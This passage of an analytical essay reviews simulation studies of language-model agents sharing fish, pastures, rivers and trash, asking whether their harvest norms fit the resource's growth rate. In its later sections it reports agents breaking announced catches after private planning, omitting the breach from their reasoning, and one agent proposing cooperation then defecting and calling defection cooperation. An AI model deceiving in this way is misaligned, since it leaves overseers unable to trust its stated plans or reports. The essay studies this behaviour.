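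The instructions may have made the change harder to notice. Every request for a law comes with an explanation that gives the capacity as 100 tons, even when it has fallen to 56. The agents' code can read the true capacity from a variable, and some agents used it. In one run with extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a law that halves the current capacity, divides by seven and rounds down to get the number of members the lake can support. At a capacity of 56 this gives four, which is correct. The law passed 3–2, and the group finished the year without starvation.

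This rule fits the capacity but not the growth rate. The half is a constant in its code, so the law would allow too many members if the fish less than doubled. A law by Qwen 3.5 Flash from the declining lake fits neither. It divides the whole stock by seven, as if the group could eat every fish, so it removes nobody until fewer than 35 tons are left. By then the sustainable yield is below 17.5 tons, enough for at most two members.

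### Did the catch limits follow the capacity?

Rehm does not publish the enacted limits for each month, but the rules of the game set a minimum. The program rejects any limit that would force an agent to starve, so an agent without savings cannot have a limit below seven tons. Five such agents can take 35 tons between them, more than either shrunken lake can replace. Unless the group had savings or had already lost a member, no limit could bring the permitted catch down to the sustainable yield.

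GPT-5.4 Mini's groups may have kept harvesting the same amount as the lake shrank. In the standard lake without laws, they averaged 35 tons a month in every run, or seven tons per agent. In the declining lake, all ten runs ended after exactly eight months, with or without laws, and in the harshest lake all ten ended after seven. A group that kept taking 35 tons a month would empty the lakes in those same months if capacity began to fall in the third month. If it began to fall in the second, as Rehm's supply figures imply, each lake would be empty a month earlier. The agents passed about 80% of the laws they proposed, but the laws made no difference to how long the groups lasted.

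The agents probably made their mistake in the good months. By taking 35 tons when 50 were available, they saved nothing for later. If the decline began in the third month, careful saving could have fed all five agents for the year even in the harshest lake, with a few tons to spare. Qwen 3.5 Flash, which took 88% of the possible harvest in the standard lake, was the only model whose five agents all survived the declining lake without laws, and they did so in two of five runs.

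Agents also died from fishing too little in the standard lake. Without laws, Mistral Large 3 preserved the fish in all five runs and never exceeded the group's limit, but on average only 1.6 of its five agents survived. The lake could have supplied 50 tons a month, and the agents needed 35.

One published measure, the share of months in which groups caught more than half the lake's capacity, is weak evidence that harvests failed to adjust. For groups with laws, the share was 20% in the standard lake, 53% in the declining one and 58% in the harshest. But feeding five agents from the lake alone takes 35 tons, which is more than half the capacity once it has fallen to 65 or 56 tons. The measure would also penalize the larger early catches that a group should make when it knows the lake is about to shrink. The results show that demand exceeded supply, as the design intended, but are little evidence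 of whether the agents had noticed the lake shrinking.

### Why the removal laws failed

In the harshest lake, agents proposed 118 laws whose preview named the agents to be removed, and passed two. Voters could reasonably object to most of these proposals because they went further than the final yield required. That yield can feed four agents if the lake is full, so removing one is enough. But 91 of the 118 laws would have removed two or more at once, often including the agent that proposed the law. A depleted lake might justify removing that many. Agents due for removal voted yes 6% of the time, and those who would stay did so only 18% of the time.

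Rehm also put a simpler law to the models outside the game. It removes one agent, and for the harshest lake the accompanying text says that four agents can survive and five cannot. Seven of the models approved it in about half of their votes (34 of 70) when they answered without extended reasoning. Across all eight models and every version of the text, approval was 50 percentage points higher for the harshest lake than for the standard one. These votes differ from those in the game in several ways, including the lack of discussion and history, but they suggest that the models respond to a shortage when they are told how many agents can survive and the law removes no more than necessary.

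Agents also respond to notes about duty and self-interest. For the harshest lake, they approved their own removal 34% of the time. A note about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and one about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%. The duty note also contains praise for removal and a promise that the sacrifice will pay off, so it goes well beyond an appeal to duty.

In a second test, voters judged different versions of a law taken from an actual run, and timing mattered even more than whether the law would affect the voter or another agent. The law received 8.3% of votes when the preview named an agent who would leave at once, compared with 54.7% when the removal would happen only if the stock later fell to ten tons. Most voters understood what they were approving, since two thirds of the reasons they gave for their votes on the deferred version's summary mentioned the removal.

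The agents were most willing to agree to removals that would come too late to do much good. Once only ten tons are left, the sustainable yield is five, too little for even one agent. In the game, all seven runs with a first removal in the first three months ended without starvation, compared with one of the six where it came in the seventh month or later. There were few runs, though, and the groups that acted early may have been healthier to begin with.

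### Reasoning, a reserve and a dictator

Extended reasoning raised the number of successful runs in the harshest lake from one in 40 to eleven in 40. The agents passed 62% of their proposals, up from 24%, and 30% of their removal laws, up from 3%. All eleven successes involved removing members, usually more than the final yield required. Fifteen runs ended with survivors, about 2.2 on average, though a full lake could feed four. Reasoning evidently helped groups act, but their actions did not fit the resource very closely.

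With a treasury of 100 tons, eleven groups again succeeded, but in a different way. Ten of them kept all five members because they passed laws to share out the reserve, which was large enough to cover a shortfall of seven tons a month for fourteen months if the agents used it. Only three models ever succeeded: Qwen 3.5 Flash in all five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large 3 in three each. GPT-5.4 Nano proposed no valid law, and GPT-5.4 Mini's groups again lasted exactly seven months.

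Most groups failed even when a dictator could decide alone, so disagreement was not the only obstacle. Six of these 40 groups succeeded, four with Qwen 3.5 122B and two with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The dictators enacted every removal law that came up, but there were only 32, and they passed slightly fewer laws per run than the voting groups. Rehm points out that this mixes the effect of concentrated power with that of making fewer laws. Abolishing the vote also cannot help models that propose nothing useful.

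### Sudden losses

Other researchers have destroyed part of a resource during a run without changing how it grows. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) compared groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents picking apples from six trees. Regrowth depended on how many apples remained on a tree, and a tree disappeared when someone took its last apple. One, two or three times in a run, the program removed each apple with a probability of 30%, 50% or 70%, but never the last one on a tree. An overharvesting bot was present throughout.

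People coped well with all nine combinations, whether or not they could talk. GPT-4 groups that could not talk did worse as the losses grew. Those that could talk held up better until the losses were both frequent and severe. But the GPT-4 groups tended to use up all the apples by the end, so they may never have had a norm that worked, and the shocks are a weak test of whether they could revise one. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest that people, unlike GPT-4 agents, spare the last apple on a tree.

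The researchers then made the apples grow back more slowly and ran the game four times as long. People kept about 60% of the trees. The researchers did not test language models in this harder version because the GPT-4 groups had already exhausted the resource in the easier one within 250 steps.

*Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* (2024) used an earlier version of this design, with apples lost in up to three rounds (the 5th, 25th and 40th). GPT-4 agents withstood these losses less well than agents trained on the game by trial and error. They did better when two greedy bots arrived in round 10 and left after five to fifteen rounds. Apples disappeared at a different pace after the bots left, which the researchers interpret as a possible adaptation to the bots' behaviour, though the pace could also have changed because fewer apples were left to pick.

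The energy reserve built by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also loses capacity during a run when agents use it heavily, but these agents cannot talk or make rules, so they have no shared norm to rewrite.

In the GovSim variant with elected leaders, the growth multiplier changes randomly during a run, but no change lasts long enough for agents to adjust a norm to it. Nobody appears to have published a simulation in which the growth rate falls permanently after language model agents have settled on a harvest.

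## Do agents respond to the story or to the arithmetic?

Researchers can also test a norm by keeping the growth rule and changing the story, as GovSim does with its lake, pasture and river. Agents that fit their norm to the resource should take about the same amount from each. If they conserve the fish but overgraze the pasture, something in the description is affecting the harvest.

Equal harvests across stories would prove little, because they could come from a calculated norm or from a habit of taking ten units of anything. Harvests could differ because agents repeat human advice about fishing and have none to repeat about factories, but also because a story makes the rules harder to follow or changes what the agents stand to gain.

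### Lake, pasture and river

Populations survived much more often at the lake than in GovSim's other two versions. Out of 80 runs in each version, 16 lasted the year at the lake, 5 in the pasture and 4 on the river. Only five models had any runs that lasted the year, so the evidence is weaker than these counts suggest.

Piatti and colleagues suggest that the lake may be easier because fishermen only have to think about fish, while shepherds have to relate sheep to grass and factory owners on the river have to relate widgets to pollution. But both conversions are one to one, so they are hardly difficult. A second variable also can't explain why Claude-3 Opus did best in the pasture and worst on the river, while Llama-3-70B, when given the safe limit, sustained the river and lost the pasture.

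The universalization sentence, which states the limit, extended survival about twice as much at the lake as on the river. *Reproducibility Study* attributes the sentence's benefit mainly to the number in it, and agents given that number don't have to calculate it. If the calculation were the obstacle, stating the limit should therefore have closed the gap between the lake and the river. The sentence's wording may be partly responsible, because the river version warns against producing "more than 10 widgets", while the rules count pallets.

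The rules differ in other small ways. The fishery's rules use the ecologists' term "carrying capacity", and the pasture's do not. A fisherman earns money from the fish he catches, whereas a shepherd saves money on feed by grazing his flock, and the sheep he leaves at home still need food. A fisherman also needs fish to work, while a real factory can keep producing beside a polluted river.

Any of these could matter, but the opposite result would have been just as easy to explain after the fact. For example, the most famous text about a shared pasture is Hardin's warning, so a model that borrows from human texts might have been most careful with grass.

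### Three stories without discussion

*Theory of Scene*, which tested a single model without discussion, allows the same comparison with many more games. The table shows the average share of the twelve rounds that the resource lasted under four of its seven reasoning prompts.

| What the prompt asks for | Lake | Pasture | River |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | 46.5% | 21.3% | 11.7% |
| Testing hypotheses about the other agents | 80.7% | 35.8% | 23.0% |
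| Rejecting choices that rest on an arbitrary convention | 84.2% | 49.7% | 43.7% |
| Working out how the task is shared | 99.0% | 72.0% | 84.5% |

The lake lasted longest under each of the seven prompts, by at least three standard errors. Since the agents couldn't talk to each other, the story must have changed each agent's individual choices.

Under the ordinary prompt, some agents in the pasture worked out that the shepherds could graze 50 hectares and the rest would grow back to 100, but each claimed all 50 for itself. Two such shepherds are enough to strip the pasture. No familiar advice about grazing would produce that number, so these agents seem to have done a calculation that left out the other four shepherds. The researchers plot first-round requests only for the pasture, so they don't show whether agents make this mistake less often at the lake.

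The most successful prompt, which asks agents to work out how the task is shared, also led to occasional mistakes. In games of 120 rounds, the lake populations kept up their harvest until the final rounds, but half of the pasture games had ended by round 12 and half of the river games by round 28. In most rounds, the shepherds and factory owners correctly took almost exactly half the stock. Then, in a single round, they divided the whole stock among themselves instead of half, which left nothing. With this prompt, the agents seem to have had the same norm in all three stories, but they applied it less reliably to grass and water than to fish.

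The story also affected how much the agents harvested. In the twelve-round games, the lake populations took about 46 tons per surviving round, and the pasture populations took about 29 flocks. If the shepherds were taking half the stock, the pasture held only about 58 hectares, so they had probably overgrazed it early on and then kept it at that lower level.

The prompt raised survival on the river from 11.7% to 84.5%. This improvement is hard to attribute to advice in the prompt, which contains nothing about rivers, pollution or conservation. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B could evidently manage the river when it was prompted to check whether the factories were all drawing on the same resource. Under the ordinary prompt, it may often have missed that they were, a mistake that would be easier to make with clean water than with fish.

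### Taking out the trash

Curvo and colleagues changed the story much more. Their agents are housemates, and the shared stock is trash, which builds up until the house becomes unlivable. Each month, the housemates decide how many units to take out, which takes time and resources, and a landlord announces how much each removed. Curvo and colleagues describe the game as mathematically equivalent to the fishery.

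| Model | Months survived at the lake | Months survived in the house |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama-2-13B, Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 12 |
| Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B | 2 | 12 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.3 | 0 |

Eight of the eleven models survived every run in the house, compared with three at the lake. (The paper's text implies nine, but its table shows that Llama-2-7B lasted the full year in only a third of its runs.) Curvo and colleagues conclude that agents perceive the two games differently even though the mathematics is the same.

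The mathematics may be the same in both games, but an outcome that counts as success in one counts as failure in the other. The paper does not print the rules of the trash game, except that the house collapses when the trash reaches 100 units. Suppose the other rules match the fishery's, so that whatever remains at the end of the month doubles. If both games start with 80 units and the five agents remove ten each a month, both stocks fall to 60, then to 20, and run out in the third month, leaving the lake empty and the house clean. If the agents remove five each instead, both stocks rise to 100, so the lake is full but the house is unlivable.

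Agents that always name a large number will therefore lose the lake and save the house, even if they ignore the story. GPT-4o-mini's agents each took 20 tons from the lake in the first month. If they each also took out 20 units of trash, they would clear even a house that held 100. The same indiscriminate behaviour, rather than the framing, could explain why five models lost every run with the lake and survived every run with the house.

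The incentives also differ, because agents are tempted to take too many fish at the lake and to take out too little trash in the house. Curvo and colleagues report no penalty for taking out a unit of trash, and a language model doesn't get tired. Unless the rules penalized effort, the agents had little reason to leave the work to others, and the dilemma was much weaker than the one at the lake.

The starting amount of trash is also unclear. The paper's list of parameters for all experiments sets the initial resource at 100, which is the best possible start for a lake but the collapse level for a house. The equivalent of a full lake would be a house with no trash. If the trash started at 100, the housemates had to remove more than half of it in the first month, before any discussion. If it started lower, they had some room for error.

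Curvo and colleagues suggest loss aversion as one explanation, meaning that agents care more about avoiding a loss than about making an equal gain. (Their conclusion calls this risk aversion, but that means preferring certain outcomes to uncertain ones.) But fishermen can also lose all their future income. The researchers changed the action, the payoff and the dangerous direction all at once, so they did not isolate loss aversion. To do that, they would have had to describe the same payoffs once as gains and once as losses.

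Their other explanation, household custom, has better support. The housemates talked about taking turns, which the fishermen never did, and Curvo and colleagues think the models learned from human texts that people rotate unpleasant chores. In one printed conversation, five DeepSeek-V3 agents had agreed to remove at least 15 units each but removed only 50 in total. They then lowered the minimum to 12 and agreed to take turns removing an extra five.

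That plan removes 65 units a month, the same as if each housemate removed 13, so the rota makes no difference to the amount of trash. Nobody in the conversation works out how much trash there will be next month, whereas a DeepSeek-V3 agent at the lake at least tried to calculate what would be left if everyone took ten tons. The housemates appear to have taken the rota from household life and based the new minimum on what they had recently managed.

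The rota is limited evidence, though. Three of the agents suggested it in nearly identical words, so it is closer to one idea than to three, and Curvo and colleagues report that the housemates only sometimes carried out such plans. A rota also assigns the work without determining how much there is, so agents could borrow the rota and still calculate the total correctly.

### The lake in Japanese

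Curvo and colleagues also kept the fishing story and translated the instructions into Japanese. They expected that a language associated with a collectivist culture might make the agents more cooperative. They used DeepL for the translation, and a non-native Japanese speaker checked part of it.

Survival hardly changed. DeepSeek-V3's populations again lasted twelve months, GPT-4o's lasted eleven instead of twelve, and GPT-4o-mini's again lasted one. Curvo and colleagues conclude that the language made no significant difference.

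The catches did change with the language, however. DeepSeek-V3's agents each took 85.8 tons over the year, down from 119.4 in English (though another of the paper's tables puts the drop at only 23.2 tons). Their monthly catch fell from almost exactly ten tons to about seven. GPT-4o's agents took more than in English, 87.4 tons each over the year compared with 71.3. The growth rule is the same in both languages, so an agent that reliably calculated its harvest would have taken ten tons a month in both.

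This evidence is weak because the paper doesn't report how much the Japanese results varied, and the whole-number survival times could each come from a single run. In English, repeated runs of these two models differed by less than a ton, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the Japanese runs may have varied more. The test also can't show whether a model calculated its norm or repeated familiar fishing advice, since it could know the same advice in both languages.

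### Resources without a story

Agents would associate fewer customs with a resource that has an invented name than with fish or trash. The pool of dollars in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* is fairly close to such a resource, but that game also differs from the fishery in its number of agents and the size of the stock, so comparing the two would not isolate the effect of the name. Agents may also have habits about money, such as splitting it equally, that they don't have about fish.

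### People respond to the story too

People also choose differently when only the description changes. In a 1981 experiment, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease. Most preferred the safe programme when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and the risky one when the same outcomes were described as deaths. Researchers don't take this as evidence that the participants were reciting something.

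A framing effect does not prove that language models are reciting advice. A story can change how much an agent trusts its neighbours, for instance, without changing how well it understands the growth rule. The agents' mistakes in the pasture also look more like unreliable arithmetic than like recited advice.

The reply gives weaker support to the claim that the agents' norms fit the resource. The lake and the pasture have the same sustainable yield, and the instructions give no reason to trust fishermen more than shepherds. Human villagers who fished carefully but overgrazed a meadow that grew back just as fast would not have a fitted norm either, even if they had never read about conservation.

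## Do the agents' conservation words match what they take?

Language model agents talk readily about sustainability, but so do the people whose writing about fishing they learned from. To judge whether a norm is borrowed from that writing, we need to know what rules people use and how well they fit them to their own resources.

### How people limit their harvests

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom compared commons that had lasted for generations and found that they shared several features, including rules that suited local conditions. In *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (1999), she adds that field researchers have found many different local arrangements in all parts of the world.

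A rule dating back to 1517 in the Swiss village of Törbel barred anyone from sending more cows to the alpine pasture than he could feed over the winter. A family's hay limited its herd, so nobody had to estimate how fast the mountain grass grew. The rule only fits the pasture, though, if hay and mountain grass do well or badly together. In Alanya, on the Turkish coast, fishers set no limit on the total catch but drew lots every September for fishing spots. Each boat then moved one spot east each day until January and one spot west each day afterward, so everybody got a turn at the best places.

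Many other fishing communities don't limit the total either. The anthropologist James Acheson and the economist James Wilson found that these communities mostly regulate where, when and how people fish. The two argued in *Order out of Chaos* (1996) for managing fisheries the same way. In the Maine lobster fishery, which Acheson studied for years, fishers throw back small lobsters, very large ones and females carrying eggs. They can do this without knowing how many lobsters there are.

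Acheson and Wilson call this approach parametric management. According to SESMAD's *Parametric management*, an entry in a Dartmouth College database on shared resources, rules that adapt to scarcity or abundance should help preserve a commons in the long run. An earlier article by Wilson, Acheson and Kleban had started a lively debate in the journal *Marine Policy* about how predictable fish stocks are. Fogarty, Hilborn and Gunderson (1997) joined it with *Chaos and parametric management*. A chapter in *The Drama of the Commons* (2002) treats fisheries as complex adaptive systems that managers control less than they tend to assume.

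In GovSim's lake, by contrast, the stock is known to the ton, the fish double on schedule, and the agents control only how much they take. They can't spare the young fish or close a spawning ground, so a model that had learned the norms of traditional fishing villages could apply few of them. The closest human counterpart of "ten tons each" is the quota, the standard tool of official fisheries management. If agents borrow their limits, they probably do so from textbooks and management plans rather than village custom.

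People also borrow norms. In *All CPRs Are Not Created Equal*, Blomquist, Schlager and Tang complain that most policy writers presume all common-pool resources are alike and pay little attention to physical differences, such as those between a fishery and an irrigation system. A quota that officials copy from one fishery to another without checking how fast the fish breed is a borrowed norm in the sense used here.

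### Do people adjust to the growth rate?

In *The Social and Ecological Determinants of Common Pool Resource Sustainability*, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015) had groups of people in a laboratory harvest a resource whose regrowth depended on how much they left. Their model predicts that even self-interested players will preserve a resource that grows back fast enough, but will deplete a slower one. The results only partly matched this prediction. Fast regrowth was necessary for preserving the resource but not sufficient, because a group also needed enough members who had been willing, in an earlier task, to follow a rule that cost them money.

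Other experiments support this. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, reviewing the laboratory literature for their energy study, report that people overuse a resource more often when they are unsure of its size and when the participants differ from one another. They also cite work in which harvests did not rise or fall steadily with scarcity. People misjudge regrowth even without rivals. When Moxnes (1998) gave each participant sole control of a simulated fish stock, they still built too many boats.

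Agents' harvests should be compared with the sustainable yield rather than with what human groups take. If agents keep harvesting at the old rate when the fish breed more slowly, they are making a mistake that people also make, but their norm still doesn't fit the resource.

### Two villages that settled on 0.6

In Gupta and colleagues' simulation, villagers set a fishing effort between 0 and 1 without knowing how fast the fish breed. The paper prints a series of community policies from one DeepSeek-R1 village and one GPT-4o village, both on the rich lake. The table gives the effort level in each policy.

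| Round | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.9 or lower |
| 20 | 0.6 | 0.8 or lower |
| 30 | 0.6 | 0.6 or lower |
| 50 | 0.6 to 0.65 | 0.6 or lower |

Both villages first recommended maximum effort and justified it on conservation grounds. GPT-4o's villagers wrote that full effort maximizes payoffs "while keeping the lake resource sustainable", and DeepSeek-R1's wrote that it would keep the lake at maximum capacity. They had no experience of the lake yet, so they can't have known whether either claim was true. Over the next thirty rounds, GPT-4o's limit fell by 40%, but the policy's vocabulary hardly changed, and every version contains some form of "sustain".

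The villagers' catches suggest that they learned something, presumably from watching the fish decline, but their words show no change in the norm.

Gupta and colleagues describe the same policies differently, writing that GPT-4o "keeps effort targets essentially unchanged". That is wrong for the run they print, though they may have had the other runs in mind. The printed run was probably unusual, because its population was still making policy in round 50, while GPT-4o's populations typically lasted about 30 rounds in this lake. One example per model is too few to show how often such a decline happened.

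Nor can anyone tell whether 0.6 was the right effort, because Gupta and colleagues don't report how many fish a given effort catches. Suppose it was exactly right. Then ten villagers at full effort would have taken about 38% of the fish each round, slightly more than the 37.5% that eventually empties this lake, and both villages were right to cut back. If each unit of effort caught fewer fish than that, 0.6 was too cautious. (The growth rate of the rich lake was also 0.6, but the villagers never saw that number, so the match is most likely a coincidence.)

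The published harvests are a rough check on whether villagers followed their policies. DeepSeek-R1's populations eventually fished slightly harder, which is consistent with the move to 0.65. GPT-4o's harvests settled lower than DeepSeek-R1's, even though the printed limits were the same by round 30. Either GPT-4o's villagers stayed well below their own limit, or GPT-4o's other villages had stricter limits. The harvests are averages over many runs, so they can't show which explanation is right.

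Some of DeepSeek-R1's later policies called for actions the game doesn't allow. From round 40, its villagers were supposed to pay part of their earnings into a common pool to support the poor, but they had no way to hand over fish. The policy for round 50 gives priority to two villagers by number, which shows that the agents were responding to their own village. But the idea of a relief fund must have come from human society, and the agents apparently never noticed that they couldn't set one up.

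Gupta and colleagues also represented each agent's final norm as a vector and measured how similar the norms were within each village. Claude Sonnet 4's villagers agreed very closely, yet their populations typically lasted only about 30 of the 50 rounds in the rich lake, so close agreement on wording is evidently not enough to keep a village alive. Models from the same provider had similar agreement scores, and whether agents started out altruistic or selfish made less difference. The researchers attribute this to how each provider trains its models. The score doesn't capture what the villagers agreed on, so it can't show whether the norms had the right content.

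### Words that came from the researchers

A model may talk about future generations because its prompt did, so the prompt is worth checking before crediting or blaming the model. Gupta and colleagues wrote eight altruistic maxims and eight selfish ones and gave each villager one at random. The altruistic maxims include "Preserve the lake for future generations" and "Leave enough fish for others and future generations". The program then included the maxim in the villager's prompts as the villager's personal strategy until the villager replaced it.

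The maxims were the same in the harsh lake and the rich one, and none contains a number. "Fish only what you need to feed your family" bases the catch on the family's needs, regardless of how many fish are in the lake. The maxim that refers most directly to the size of the stock is a selfish one, "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant".

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, the agents' instructions contain five guidelines for the fishing community, adapted from the UN code for responsible fisheries. The agents should keep fish populations healthy for the long term, err on the side of conservation when unsure, avoid damaging habitats, handle fish gently, and report their catches honestly. Fishers are also supposed to clean their gear so that it doesn't spread non-native species, but the agents have no gear. They can only choose a whole number of fish between 0 and 100, send messages,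 and report each other.

The guidelines contain no number either, and the instructions mention that the fish regenerate without giving the rate. With a capacity of 3,000 fish and a regeneration rate of 0.3, the lake can replace at most 225 fish a round. That is about 56 per agent in the smallest group, which has four agents, and about 11 in the largest, which has twenty. Agents in every group read the same five guidelines, so an agent could repeat them accurately without knowing whether to take 11 fish or 56.

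The researchers used another language model, GPT-5-mini, to decide whether an agent had broken the guidelines. It received the guidelines and the agent's last three rounds of reasoning and actions, but its instructions contained no formula for a sustainable catch. An agent's stated concern for the ecosystem could therefore have influenced the verdict on its harvest. This may be acceptable for the experiment's purpose, which was to study how agents report one another, but the resulting violation rates can't show whether agents' words match their catches.

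Some prompts explicitly ask for conservation talk. In the GovSim variant with elected leaders, Faulkner and colleagues ask every candidate to begin its agenda with "Your principles for sustainable fishing", so a candidate that writes about sustainability is following instructions.

### When would the words count as recitation?

Agents can use human phrases without having borrowed a human norm. It would be a stronger sign of recitation if they stated the same limit at every growth rate and harvested accordingly, or if groups that promised to protect the lake took as much as groups that promised nothing.

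Keeping the same vocabulary would be harmless if the agents' limit and catches still changed with the yield, as they may have in the GPT-4o village. It would be more worrying if a group announced a lower limit whenever the fish bred more slowly but kept taking the same amount, because anyone who read only its discussions would conclude that it had adjusted.

Agents can also keep an agreement and still overfish. In the mixed group that Curvo and colleagues describe, the agents agreed on ten tons each and nobody took more the next month, but by then the lake could sustain only eight tons each.

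Researchers have not yet published agents' norms from two growth rates side by side, so the first sign is untested. They have studied the second sign in simpler games.

### Do agents take what they announce?

The most direct test is in *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In one of its six games, five fishermen share a lake, and each can catch up to five fish a round. If the group catches more than 15 in total, the lake collapses and everybody gets nothing for that round. Otherwise, they keep what they caught, so the best equal catch is three fish each.

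In every round, each agent writes a private plan, tells the others how much it will catch, and chooses its actual catch after seeing all the announcements. The researchers ran 20 trials of ten rounds for each model. An announcement counts as broken if the agent catches any other amount.

| Model | Announcements broken, all rounds | First round | Last round | Fish kept per agent per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
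| GPT-5.2 | 74.2% | 86% | 71% | 1.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.8% | 95% | 41% | 1.15 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 10.1% | 31% | 7% | 2.05 |

The three models differ in how reliably they follow their announcements about fish. Llama-4-Maverick usually did what it announced and kept the most fish, although it left about a third of the safe catch in the water. Claude Opus 4.6's agents earned nothing in the first round of any trial, almost certainly because the lake collapsed every time, but they broke fewer announcements in later rounds.

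When agents broke their announcements, many had already planned to do so in private. Judged by these plans, Claude Opus 4.6 had planned 89% of its deviations, GPT-5.2 54% and Llama-4-Maverick 28%. As Shi and colleagues point out, the plans are also text the model produced, so they may not show how it actually reached its choice.

An agent can break its word by taking less than it announced. Suppose the five agents announce 4, 4, 3, 3 and 3 fish, a total of 17, which would collapse the lake. If one of the agents that announced 4 takes only 2, it has broken its word and saved everyone's catch. The published rates don't separate such cases from those in which an agent took more than it announced. The low earnings of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 suggest that taking more was common, since the group loses everything when its total catch is too large.

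Results from mixed groups are also suggestive. When a single Claude Opus 4.6 agent fished with four Llama-4-Maverick agents and announced first, it kept about 3.6 fish a round while the others kept about 2.1 each. The lake could sustain this because the Llama agents kept so few. If four agents take two fish each, the fifth can take the maximum of five and the total is still 13.

These percentages don't carry over to GovSim. The lake in this game recovers fully after every collapse, so the agents never damage next month's stock. Their instructions tell them to maximize their payout, and they announce a single number rather than a norm that the group has discussed. The same models also behaved very differently in the other games. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke an announcement in a game where everyone's reward depends on the least hard-working player, and Llama-4-Maverick, the most reliable model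 in the lake game, broke nearly all of its announcements in two of the others.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that nine models departed from a public promise in 56.6% of cases, averaged over six games played only once. The researchers wrote the promises and assigned them to the models, so this figure does not measure how often agents go back on their own word. A more useful result is that when most of the models broke a promise, they usually did not mention in their reasoning that they were doing so. If this also happens in commons simulations, reading the agents' reasoning for signs of bad faith will miss most of the mismatches.

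Agents can also misdescribe what they are doing. *From Apology to Action* (2026) includes a few exchanges from a game where two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. In one, a Claude agent proposed that both cooperate and then defected. In another, it described mutual defection as cooperation. In other exchanges, Gemini and GPT-5.5 agents offered to cooperate, and cooperation followed. The researchers selected these exchanges as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often agents behave in these ways. But describing defection as cooperation resembles the first policy in the GPT-4o village, where the agents called the maximum possible effort sustainable.

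The evidence from GovSim itself is indirect. Piatti and colleagues report that most conversations ended with a limit at or below the sustainable one. Yet even with discussion, agents of the four strongest models exceeded the sustainable limit in about a quarter of their harvests. Some of that excess comes from January, before the agents have agreed to anything. Some may come from agents who kept to a limit after the stock had fallen too low to sustain it, and some from agents who took more than they had agreed to. The published averages don't separate these causes.

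Comparing agents' words with their catch would be easier where they write their rules as code. In the shrinking-lake experiment in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, a law can set each agent's maximum catch for the next round and take back a fraction of any catch above it. The program can compare this limit directly with the catch, so nobody has to interpret it.

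### Correct numbers in familiar words

One could argue that the wording shouldn't matter, because an agent that talks about future generations may still have calculated the sustainable yield.

The printed transcripts contain calculations as well as slogans. In the mixed group's conversation, the agent that proposed ten tons each first asked whether a limit would keep the lake sustainable, then supported its number with the doubling rule. It wrongly assumed the lake was full, but it did more than recite a slogan, because it used this lake's growth rule. Two of its neighbours then endorsed the limit because it would "maintain the lake's carrying capacity". They showed no calculation, and their reason isn't quite right, since the carrying capacity is fixed whatever they catch. A third neighbour simply called the limit a solid plan.

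A sample agenda from the elected-leader experiment is closer to a fitted norm. The candidate promises to calculate a total catch from the current fish population and the expected regeneration factor, and to divide it equally among the eight fishers. If a leader did this every month, the limit would follow the growth rate. But the agenda gives no formula, and its only figures are an example in which a limit of 40 tons gives each fisher five tons, so whether the norm is fitted depends on how the leader uses the regeneration factor once in office.

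An agent can also take the right amount while describing its plan in borrowed words that imply a different amount. In one of the *Theory of Scene* games, an agent at the full, doubling lake called its plan the optimal strategy for a logistic growth model with a capacity of 100 and a growth rate of 1. Under that standard textbook model, the lake could sustain a catch of only five tons a month for each of the five agents. The agent took ten, which is the right amount for the doubling lake.

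The agent may have calculated its harvest from the doubling rule and added the textbook term without using it. Or it may have mixed up two textbook quantities. For a logistic stock, the best amount of fish to leave is half the capacity, and an agent that mistook those 50 tons for the catch would also arrive at ten tons each. At a growth multiplier of 2, the agent would take ten tons under either explanation. At 1.5, it would take about 6.7 tons if it used the growth rule, but still ten if it made the textbook mistake.

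## What experiment would tell a fitted norm from a borrowed one?

A decisive experiment would offer agents the same stock at several growth rates and record how much they take. It would need little new software because the GovSim code is public. Published studies have used parts of the design proposed below, but nobody appears to have run all of it.

### The lake and what changes

Five agents fish for twelve months, as in the standard game, but the lake holds 600 tons instead of 100, and the collapse limit is 30 tons instead of 5. By the yield formula, a full lake supplies 100, 200, 300 or 400 tons a month at growth multipliers of 1.2, 1.5, 2 and 3. Each agent's correct share is therefore 20, 40, 60 or 80 tons, which requires no rounding and never equals the ten tons of the published game.

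The description also varies between groups. Some groups fish in a lake, and others are housemates who leave bags of trash in a shared yard. Each bag saves its owner a disposal fee but uses up free space, and the remaining space multiplies by the next month. Naming a large number is therefore as dangerous in the yard as at the lake, unlike in the trash game that Curvo and colleagues ran. In the third description, the resource is an invented substance, which should get a new name in each run because any single made-up word might have associations of its own. *Framing the Game* (Robinson and Burden, 2025) similarly uses language models to generate new scenarios while keeping the underlying game fixed.

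Half the groups read the growth rule in their instructions, and the other half must infer it from how the stock changes. Agents can talk in only half the groups. Those groups should have one conversation before anyone harvests, as in the fishery in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, where the opening round is only for messages. Otherwise no group would have talked before its first harvest.

With four growth rates, three descriptions, two kinds of instructions and two rules about talking, there are 48 combinations.

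### What each norm predicts

The main result is the group's harvest from a full lake, plotted against the sustainable yield. The slope of the line through the four points is the number of extra tons the group takes for each extra ton of sustainable yield.

| Norm | g = 1.2 | g = 1.5 | g = 2 | g = 3 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sustainable yield | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | |
| Fitted | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 1 |
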